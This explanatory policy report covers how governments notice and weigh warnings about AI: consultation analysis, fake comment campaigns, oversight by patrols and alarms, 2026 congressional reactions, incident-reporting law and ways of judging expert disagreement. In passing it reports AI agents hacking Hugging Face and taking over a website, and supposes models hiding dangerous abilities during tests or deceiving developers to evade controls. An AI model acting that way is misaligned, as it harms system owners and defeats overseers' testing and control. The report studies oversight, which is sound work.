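|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1 | 0.99997 | No |
| Tool B | 2,000 | 0.933 | Yes |

Tool A wins easily on the usual measure, and a ministry that used it would pass a rule that developers could evade.

Checking a random sample helps little. If officials read 300 of the 10,000 comments, they have about a 95% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 1% of them, but only a 3% chance of seeing the engineer's comment. Ranking the themes doesn't help either. When the Incubator tested whether Consult's errors changed the order of themes in the benefits consultation, the test left out any theme in fewer than 5% of responses. That cutoff is sensible for measuring broad opinion, but with 10,000 comments it would exclude a point made by 499 people.

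The most useful safeguard would be a tool that recognised when a comment fitted none of the existing themes. In the Scottish evaluation, Consult used the label "Other" 47 times and reviewers used it 793 times, though some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or points that an earlier, longer list of themes had covered. In the benefits evaluation, Consult did not have this option, and reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, roughly 3,200, as "None of the above". The Incubator took this low figure as reassurance that the list was complete, but those responses are the best place to start looking for a loophole.

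The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights". The department reports that the tool found 90% of them. But reviewers started from the tool's list and read only a sample of responses, so they probably would not have noticed a rare point that the tool missed in the responses they didn't read. The department also hoped to use the model's probabilities to flag doubtful decisions, but the model assigned a probability close to 100% to every decision tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

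A ministry could instead have people read every comment that doesn't seem to fit. If 450 of 10,000 comments (4.5%) didn't seem to fit and an official spent two minutes on each, the work would take 15 hours.

### Machine-written comments

Fake comments predate modern language models. In 2017, a US consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted over 7.7 million of the fake comments under invented names, using automated software.

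Language models make such comments harder to spot because each one can be different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019) that people did no better than guessing when asked to tell the generated comments from human ones.

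Removing duplicates would catch few machine-written comments whose wording varies, and a tool that sorts comments by theme could increase their influence. If the most common theme appears in 3,000 of 10,000 genuine comments, 4,000 machine-written comments on another theme could move that theme to the top of the summary. Matching comments by meaning instead of wording would group the machine-written ones together, but it would also group comments from people who independently had the same concern, and might hide the details that made their comments different.

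Identity checks make it harder to submit comments under thousands of invented names. They also deter some real people, such as an employee who wants to criticise an AI developer without their employer finding out, or someone who lacks the right documents. An agency could verify people privately and publish their comments without names, but commenters would have to trust it with their details. Even then, a campaign could persuade real people to submit text they had not read.

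Software that detects machine-written text can't determine whether a comment expresses a real person's opinion, because people may use AI to write what they think. People writing in a second language, or with a disability that makes writing difficult, have particular reason to do so. Detectors also make mistakes. If one wrongly flagged 2% of 9,000 comments that people had written unaided, 180 people would have to prove they wrote their comments or have them disregarded.

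Officials can avoid much of the problem by weighing arguments instead of counting letters. A thousand copies of a claim about the threshold then count no more than one, and the engineer's loophole counts even if a machine helped describe it. The Department for Transport's guidance already partly follows this approach, advising analysts to describe themes in broad proportions because respondents are not a representative sample. But someone must still judge the arguments, and machines can produce plausible ones faster than officials can check them. The approach also favours people who can write like lawyers or engineers. A parent who says that a chatbot frightened their child has no technical argument, and a thousand parents saying the same thing would count no more than one. A government that wants to know how widespread such experiences are would do better to survey a random sample of the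 public, which costs more but does not depend on who chose to write in.

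## How warnings about AI reach the top of the agenda

A warning about AI may concern something a government did not think to ask about in its consultations, and it often arrives when officials are busy with other work. Governments can look for problems themselves or wait for outsiders to report them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and object to them, and it steps in when they complain.

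McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes up legislators' time with conduct that bothers nobody, and it can miss conduct that people do object to because it covers only a sample. With alarms, outsiders do most of the searching at their own expense, and the legislator who responds gets the credit. Congress still patrols, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

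The same distinction applies to AI developers, but fire alarms work less well for them. Fire alarms depend on somebody noticing the harm, realising that an AI system caused it, and reporting it while there is still time to act. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) break into a computer network overnight, the report may come after the damage is done. If a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, there is no victim to complain, and only the developer's employees are likely to find out.

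A patrol can find problems that have no victims yet, but it needs skilled staff and access to the models, and it leaves gaps between visits. Illinois legislators have passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier models (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). A problem that starts at a random time between yearly audits will wait an average of six months for the next one. If METR is right that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models will by then handle tasks about three times as long.

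Someone also has to respond to a warning. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about when individual legislators decide to intervene.

### The record since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose sevenfold the following year, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). The table combines these witness counts with counts of state bills from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and state laws from Stanford HAI. The 2026 figures come from a June report on state bills and from Brennen's count of laws.

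| Year | Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18 | – | – |
| 2023 | 131 | under 200 | 49 |
| 2024 | under 102 | 635 | 131 |
| 2025 | 102 | 1,208 | 150 |
| 2026 | – | 1,346 (June report) | 109 (by 1 July) |

Elsewhere the growth was steadier. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21% in 2024, from 1,557 to 1,889.

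ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise in 2023, but public warnings that spring may also have contributed. They included the open letter calling for a six-month pause and a statement by researchers and executives comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT may have prompted both the warnings and the hearings, in which case the warnings could have added little.

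By 2025, the number of bills had grown more than sixfold, while the number of witnesses at hearings was still below its 2023 peak. Bills are a weak sign of serious attention because any legislator can introduce one, whereas a committee has limited days for hearings. According to MultiState, the share of bills that became law fell from 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and that the number of states enacting any had fallen from 39 to 29.

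Totals from different trackers are hard to compare. The June report found 1,346 bills in 48 states, while Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives more than 1,500 in only 45, so the two must define an AI bill differently. MultiState notes that four states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so a count covering 48 probably includes special sessions or bills left over from 2025. Another 21 states discard unfinished bills after the first year of a two-year session, and reintroducing those bills raises the total without any increase in attention to AI. The upward trend does not depend on these details. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives a narrower count of bills about the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

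Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, show how hard it is to identify what prompts lawmakers to act. In August 2025, lawsuits following a teenager's suicide drew lawmakers' attention to these products. Two states passed laws on them that year, and 14 did so in the first half of 2026. The lawsuits seem to have led to the laws, but the 2026 laws also followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed officials to challenge state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. Brennen suggests that the exception may have influenced which laws states chose to pass. It gave legislators who wanted to act on AI a reason to choose chatbots, even if they had never heard of the lawsuits.

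### September 2026

Congress's reaction to AI in September 2026 was much more sudden. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described a series of incidents that had drawn little response. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May they had also taken over a German website and used it as a message board, and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

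The following week, warnings from people at Anthropic received far more attention. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On 11 September, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) described the reaction on Capitol Hill. The same day, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models.

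Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation got lawmakers' attention when hacked websites had not. That is plausible, because a warning is more credible when someone gives up a job to issue it, and the story is easy to follow. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that was harder to monitor, only days before. Senators were about to return to Washington, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. The earlier incidents may also have made lawmakers readier to believe Coxon. We cannot know how they would have reacted that September without the resignation, and the evidence of a "panic" comes from journalists' reports rather than from measurements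 over time.

Attention did not quickly produce agreement. Gold and Wu reported on 14 September that lawmakers remained divided (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Other Republicans doubted the motives of the industry leaders issuing the warnings (Prior, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, 2026).

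By 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Institutional friction would produce this pattern, because talking about a subject takes a legislator much less effort than passing a bill.

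### Media storms

In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested whether a burst of news affects Congress more than the same amount of ordinary coverage. They compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. They measured one of the inputs to government, news coverage, whereas the budget studies inferred how governments process information from the resulting decisions.

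They defined a *media storm* as coverage of a topic that grows by at least 150% in a week, fills at least 20% of the front page and lasts at least a week. Their main analysis covers 16 areas of domestic policy and 61 storms, including storms about Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting. For each month, they compared a topic's share of hearings with its average share of the front page over the previous three months.

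Without a media storm, each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with an increase of 0.26 percentage points in the share of Congress's hearings. The increase was 0.39 points with a storm in one of the three months and 0.53 with storms in two. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that Congress responds more strongly to each story once coverage passes a threshold.

This does not mean that every storm brings extra hearings. The model also includes a negative effect for the storm itself, so the difference that one storm month makes, at a given level of coverage, is

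extra share of hearings = 0.134 × share of front page − 2.40

with all quantities in percentage points. The result is positive only when a topic averages more than about 18% of the front page over three months. At 30%, a storm month adds 1.6 points to the topic's share of hearings, but at 10% it subtracts 1.1. A storm that fades after a week or two may therefore bring no more hearings than the same number of stories spread over three months, and possibly fewer.

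Walgrave and colleagues also analyzed months with and without recent media storms separately. The effect of coverage was 0.68 after storms and 0.20 otherwise, but there were few storms and the difference was only marginally significant. They do not claim that newspapers move Congress by themselves. Newspapers report real events, and the analysis did not control for how serious those events were. The hurricane itself may have led Congress to hold more hearings about Katrina, perhaps even with half the coverage.

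### Public and official attention to AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019. The data included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI but only 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress.

When public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, or 22.4% above its average. A similar rise in congressional tweeting was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. These figures compare activity in the same week, so they cannot show whose attention rose first. Schiff therefore ran a second model that used data from the previous two weeks and included coverage in the *New York Times*. In that model, public attention predicted later attention in Congress and accounted for 9–10% of its variation.

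Public tweets about innovation and the economy were associated with a 20.2% rise in similar tweets from Congress. For tweets about ethical questions, such as bias and privacy, the rise was 13.1%, which could be due to chance. These results did not support Schiff's expectation that the public would have most influence on ethics, because ordinary people bear the consequences. Congress posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, so the public's influence there remains uncertain. Over the three years, though, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only to about 8%, so members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from somewhere else.

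People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and many probably work in technology. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because an event that neither model includes could prompt the public and Congress to tweet at the same time. Several such events occurred in September 2026.

### Formal alarms

A warning that depends on news coverage may fail because it comes during a recess. Formal alarms avoid this by setting in advance what someone must report, to whom and how quickly.

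A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government has agreed to act. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model without extra safeguards if tests show it can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold is based on the danger itself, but it works only if the tests reveal the ability.

Laws therefore often use the amount of computation used in training as a rough substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models itself, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.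 A computation threshold gives early notice because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, but it misses dangerous models that took less computation to train.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model used it outside a test to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If agents took over a website and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not meet the definition unless they had also deceived their developer in this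 way.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property, fundamental rights or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for signatories' first reports.

| Type of incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
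| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines only start once the developer knows of its model's involvement, so they do nothing about incidents that it fails to notice.

Governments also need to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an American company's AI agents escaped its control and attacked Chinese computers, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but China might not believe it, because a state that had launched such an attack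 deliberately would also have reason to call it an accident. The message would be more credible if it included details that China could check, such as which computers the agents were using, though this might reveal secrets.

### Screening the reports

Reporting duties create a new demand on attention, because somebody has to decide which reports a minister should see. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports a year, of which 5 are serious. Its first screen passes 80% of the serious reports and 10% of the harmless ones. A second screen checks the reports that pass the first, and passes 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The two screens make their errors independently.

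| | Serious | Harmless | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5 | 195 | 2.5% |
| Passed by the first screen | 4 | about 20 | 17% |
| Passed by both screens | 3.6 | about 2 | 65% |
| Passed by at least one screen | 4.9 | about 37 | 12% |

Five out of six reports that pass the first screen are harmless, even though the screen sounds accurate, because harmless reports are so common. The second screen removes most of these, but also removes 0.4 serious reports a year. With both screens, the minister never hears about 1.4 of the 5 serious cases each year.

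The last row shows the opposite policy, in which all 200 reports go through both screens and the minister sees any report that passes either one. This misses only one serious report every ten years but sends the minister about 42 reports a year instead of between five and six.

The second screen helps much less if it isn't independent of the first. A second reviewer who reads only the first one's summary may be fooled by the same misleading detail. If half of the harmless reports that get past the first screen also get past the second, the minister gets about ten harmless reports instead of two, and the second screen still loses 0.4 serious ones.

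### Missed cases and alarm fatigue

Adding the second screen spares the minister about 17.5 harmless reports a year but loses 0.4 serious ones, or about 44 harmless reports for each serious one. The second screen is therefore worthwhile if missing a serious case does less harm than 44 unnecessary briefings. That may well be true for a chatbot that gave bad financial advice to a few hundred people, but most ministers would prefer the extra briefings to missing a report of agents that escaped their developer's control. An agency could therefore require ordinary reports to pass both screens, and reports of a possible catastrophe to pass only one of them.

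This calculation assumes that the minister takes every report equally seriously, however many turn out to be harmless. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. The minister receives 4 serious reports among about 20 harmless ones when the agency uses only the first screen. If fatigue makes the minister dismiss more than one in ten of the serious reports, fewer than 3.6 get a response, and the agency would do better with both screens.

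The people who set the threshold should not be those who gain from setting it too high or too low. A developer is likely to set it too high, because a false alarm can delay its product and embarrass it, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. Agency staff may set it too low, because they get the blame for a missed disaster while someone else reads the extra reports. Ministers or legislators are better placed to decide how many unnecessary briefings they would accept to avoid missing one serious case. Technical staff can then turn that decision into test scores and reporting rules, and revise them as models change.

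Someone should also check the reports that the screens reject. In the example, the first screen rejects about 176 reports, of which one, on average, is serious. A small random sample would probably miss it, just as it would probably miss the engineer's comment in a mass consultation. But one analyst could read all 176 in 44 hours, at fifteen minutes each, so the agency has little reason to leave any unread.

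A screen cannot catch an incident that the developer does not report. If developers report only half of their serious incidents, another five go unreported each year. An employee might reveal them, and Brennen notes that Connecticut has enacted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers without requiring the developers to report incidents. Otherwise, the agency needs a patrol by inspectors who can examine the company's own records.

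## How a non-expert can judge who is an expert

An official who notices a warning about AI must decide whether to believe it, often when another expert is saying the opposite. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. The novice does not know the correct answer, so they cannot check the experts' answers against it.

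Suppose a legislative committee asks two computer scientists, Rao and Lind, how soon AI will be able to automate AI research, developing its successors with little human help. Rao expects this by 2028, and Lind does not expect it before 2040. Real forecasts differ just as much. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives around 2050 as the median expert forecast from the institute's panel for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform most professionals at nearly all their desk work.

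Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the committee could use: the witnesses' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### Arguments and rebuttals

Rao argues that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. Lind replies that the tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, while research depends on judgment. Anyone on the committee can look up the doubling time, but the disagreement depends on whether success on the tests carries over to research. Goldman calls this kind of question *esoteric*, meaning that only people inside the field can assess it.

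Goldman thinks the committee can still learn something from the exchange. If Lind rebuts every point Rao makes and Rao never rebuts Lind's, the best explanation may be that Lind knows more. The committee would then trust Lind because of how the argument went, without being able to check its premises. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, since a coached witness can learn to give them.

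A witness's ability to answer objections is probably weaker evidence of expertise now, because either witness can use a language model to prepare a plausible reply to almost any objection the night before. The committee might learn more by asking each witness to state the other's best argument and to say what evidence within the next year would change their own predicted date.

### When agreement adds evidence

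Lind could add that most AI researchers share this view. How far that should sway the committee depends on how they came to share it. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which tells a person how much to change a belief in response to evidence. Let H be Lind's claim that AI will not automate AI research before 2040. Learning that an expert X believes H multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

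Learning that another expert, Y, agrees with X multiplies the odds again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y would agree with X equally often whether X was right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right.

Suppose the committee starts with even odds, and an expert judging alone is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. One such expert raises the probability of H to 67%, and ten raise it to 99.9%. If nine of the ten just follow the other one, the probability stays at 67%. If each of the nine does a little checking, enough to be 1.2 times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false, the probability reaches 91%. A minority can therefore have the stronger case. Three independent experts who reject H would outweigh one supporter with nine followers, leaving odds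 of 4 to 1 against H.

One expert's opinion can be partly independent of another's if the first expert has separate evidence, such as another experiment, or has heard the second's reasons and tried hard to find a flaw in them. Forecasts about automating AI research are unlikely to be very independent, since many forecasters start from the same METR chart. The committee could ask each expert what they would believe if that chart did not exist.

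In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but says that followers can add evidence. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to follow. Suppose the committee thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If X endorses a claim H, X's word alone makes H 70% likely. Now suppose Y knows the field well enough to follow 80% of good judges and only 20% of guessers. Y's decision to follow X makes it 80% likely that X is a good judge, which raises the probability of H to 82%, even though Y never examined H. Followers who chose X only because X is famous would add no evidence.

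### Credentials and papers written by AI

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners award them to people who have mastered what the examiners believe. Rao and Lind both have doctorates in machine learning, so the committee can assume that they understand how models work. But no university examines its students on when AI research will be automated, so the doctorates are not evidence of expertise on that question.

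Professional standing is a poor guide to accuracy among people who all have the basic credentials. Mark Burgman and colleagues, in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts were consistent about who ranked highest, but their rankings predicted performance poorly. Larger differences in training seem to matter. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers did significantly better than their students on technical questions.

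Published papers used to give outsiders better evidence of expertise than a degree did, because few people could write a good paper without understanding the subject. AI has made that easier. Suppose that half of all researchers are strong, and that 80% of strong researchers and 10% of weak ones could once get a paper into a leading conference. A researcher with such a paper was then 89% likely to be strong. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 70%, the probability falls to 58%, even if the papers are better than before.

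Theoretical computer scientists are already trying new ways to check that authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

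Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a separate group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. The group also urged committees to test how well the candidate understands these works.

Both responses test whether an author can explain a result, rather than whether they can produce one. An author can rehearse a video from a script that a model wrote, so answers to live questions are harder to fake. Hiring committees can ask such questions because their members are specialists, but a legislative committee usually cannot. It could instead ask which specialists have questioned a witness about the work, and put less weight on a long list of recent papers.

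### Builders, interpreters and forecasters

Someone can understand a field well without being able to work in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among specialists.

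Collins, who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, tested the idea on himself. He and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins, as Nature reported in *Sociologist fools physics judges* (2006). An adviser who has never trained a model may therefore be able to explain AI research accurately to a committee. But a committee cannot infer that a witness has trained a model because the witness talks fluently about it.

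Neither kind of expertise covers everything the committee wants to know about automated AI research.

| Question | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|
| Can current models run a research project without help? | Engineers and evaluators who have tried it |
| Does AI research depend more on ideas or on computing power? | Researchers and managers at developers, and economists who study research |
| When will AI overcome the remaining obstacles? | People with good forecasting records |
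| What may the government require of developers? | Lawyers |
| What would a rule cost, and who could enforce it? | Economists, and officials who have run similar schemes |

A single claim by an expert can go beyond their expertise in several ways. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hinton knew a great deal about whether AI could learn to read scans. He had less reason to know about the rest of a radiologist's job, legal liability, or how many more scans doctors would order if reading them became cheaper. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025).

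### Whether technologists should lead

Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argues that the US government relies on technologists for answers they cannot give. By Mittelsteadt's count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. The paper's main example is a task force that Congress set up to study a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The law required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts in AI or related fields.

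The case for the pool rested on the economic claim that the cost of computing kept people outside the large companies from innovating. The task force's report gave detailed plans for running the pool, but only two paragraphs in its 104 pages described the problem the pool would solve. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing costs are seldom a serious barrier.

This shows that the report neglected an important question, but the reason may not be who was on the task force. Congress had asked for a study of how to create the pool, and economists given the same instructions might also have written mostly about how to run it. The claim about barriers is also open to dispute, and economists would be the people qualified to dispute it.

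Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, agrees that governments need more technical staff and objects only to giving technologists the whole job. A government can follow that advice by deciding what question it is asking before looking for an expert. Rao and Lind may be the right people to explain what AI systems can do, but not to judge whether a licensing scheme would work.

### Interests and track records

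Suppose Rao works for an AI developer that is raising money and Lind works for a university. If the committee knows of no other difference between them, Goldman advises trusting Lind more. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap could arise without anyone distorting results, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

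A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. AI researchers gain money and prominence when governments believe AI will soon transform the world, so Lind may also overestimate AI's pace, though by less than Rao.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence available to a novice, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will occur over a given city, but on the day everyone there can see whether the astronomers were right. Neither Rao nor Lind has a record on the automation of AI research, which has either not happened yet or is only partly under way. But they may have predicted in 2024 how AI would score on some test in 2026.

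One striking success proves little when many people are making predictions. If a hundred commentators each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right, and those five will get invited to testify. A committee needs to see all of a witness's forecasts, including the failures.

### Cooke's method

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to create a track record for experts, known as the Classical Model or Cooke's method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the organiser asks the experts "seed questions", whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. For AI, these might concern unpublished test results or figures that a statistics office will release next week.

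For each question, experts give a low estimate, which they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate (50%) and a high estimate (95%). The three estimates create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the shares of true values that fall in these intervals should be close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the shares that actually do, and N the number of questions. The distance between the two sets of shares is

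D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

and the calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2ND)

where χ²₃ is a random quantity that follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table compares two experts who each answered ten questions.

| True values in the four intervals | D | 2ND | Calibration score |
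|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 1.363 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions. The expert with the very low score was overconfident. Nine of the ten true values should have fallen between the expert's low and high estimates, but only two did.

An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving ranges so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Cooke therefore also scores how informative the estimates are. Let r be the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. The information score for one question is

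J = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the organiser averages it over all the questions. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, estimates of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and the narrower estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.

An expert's weight is C multiplied by the average J. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the question that matters. Suppose the well-calibrated expert in the table always gave the wide ranges and the overconfident one always gave the narrow ranges. The narrow ranges are five times as informative, but the well-calibrated expert gets about 30,000 times as much weight. Informativeness has little influence unless the experts are similarly well calibrated.

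Ten questions are little evidence for such extreme weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), critics also point out that experts can sometimes improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe, and that the weights depend on which questions the organiser chooses.

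That paper also raises a problem that is especially serious for AI. The formula treats the questions as independent, so one surprise that affects several answers can ruin a well-calibrated expert's score. If all ten questions were about AI tests, unexpectedly fast progress could push five true values above the expert's high estimates. With three of the other values in the second interval and two in the third, the formula would count one mistake five times, and the score would fall to about 0.0006.

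### Whether the weights work

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them. Overall, weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and informative results than weighting them equally.

Early comparisons of this kind gave the method an unfair advantage. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes that, in a comparison covering 45 experiments, researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Any method that rewards good answers will do well when researchers test it on those same answers.

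Cross-validation is a fairer test. Researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions, then check how well the weighted average predicts the answers to the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* reports that performance weights also did better when researchers tested 62 studies this way, though the figures come from Cooke. In the earlier *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 later studies, on a measure that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. The performance-weighted averages were less accurate than the equally weighted ones on the questions not used to set the weights, but scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative.

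The choice between the two therefore depends on what an official needs. A narrower range helps an official deciding how many safety inspectors to hire, but one preparing for the worst case might prefer the wider and more accurate range. Even cross-validation tests the weights only on other seed questions. Until AI automates research, nobody can check whether the experts who predicted next week's figures well are also better at predicting when that will happen.

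### Who predicted AI progress best

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that when leaders promised something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

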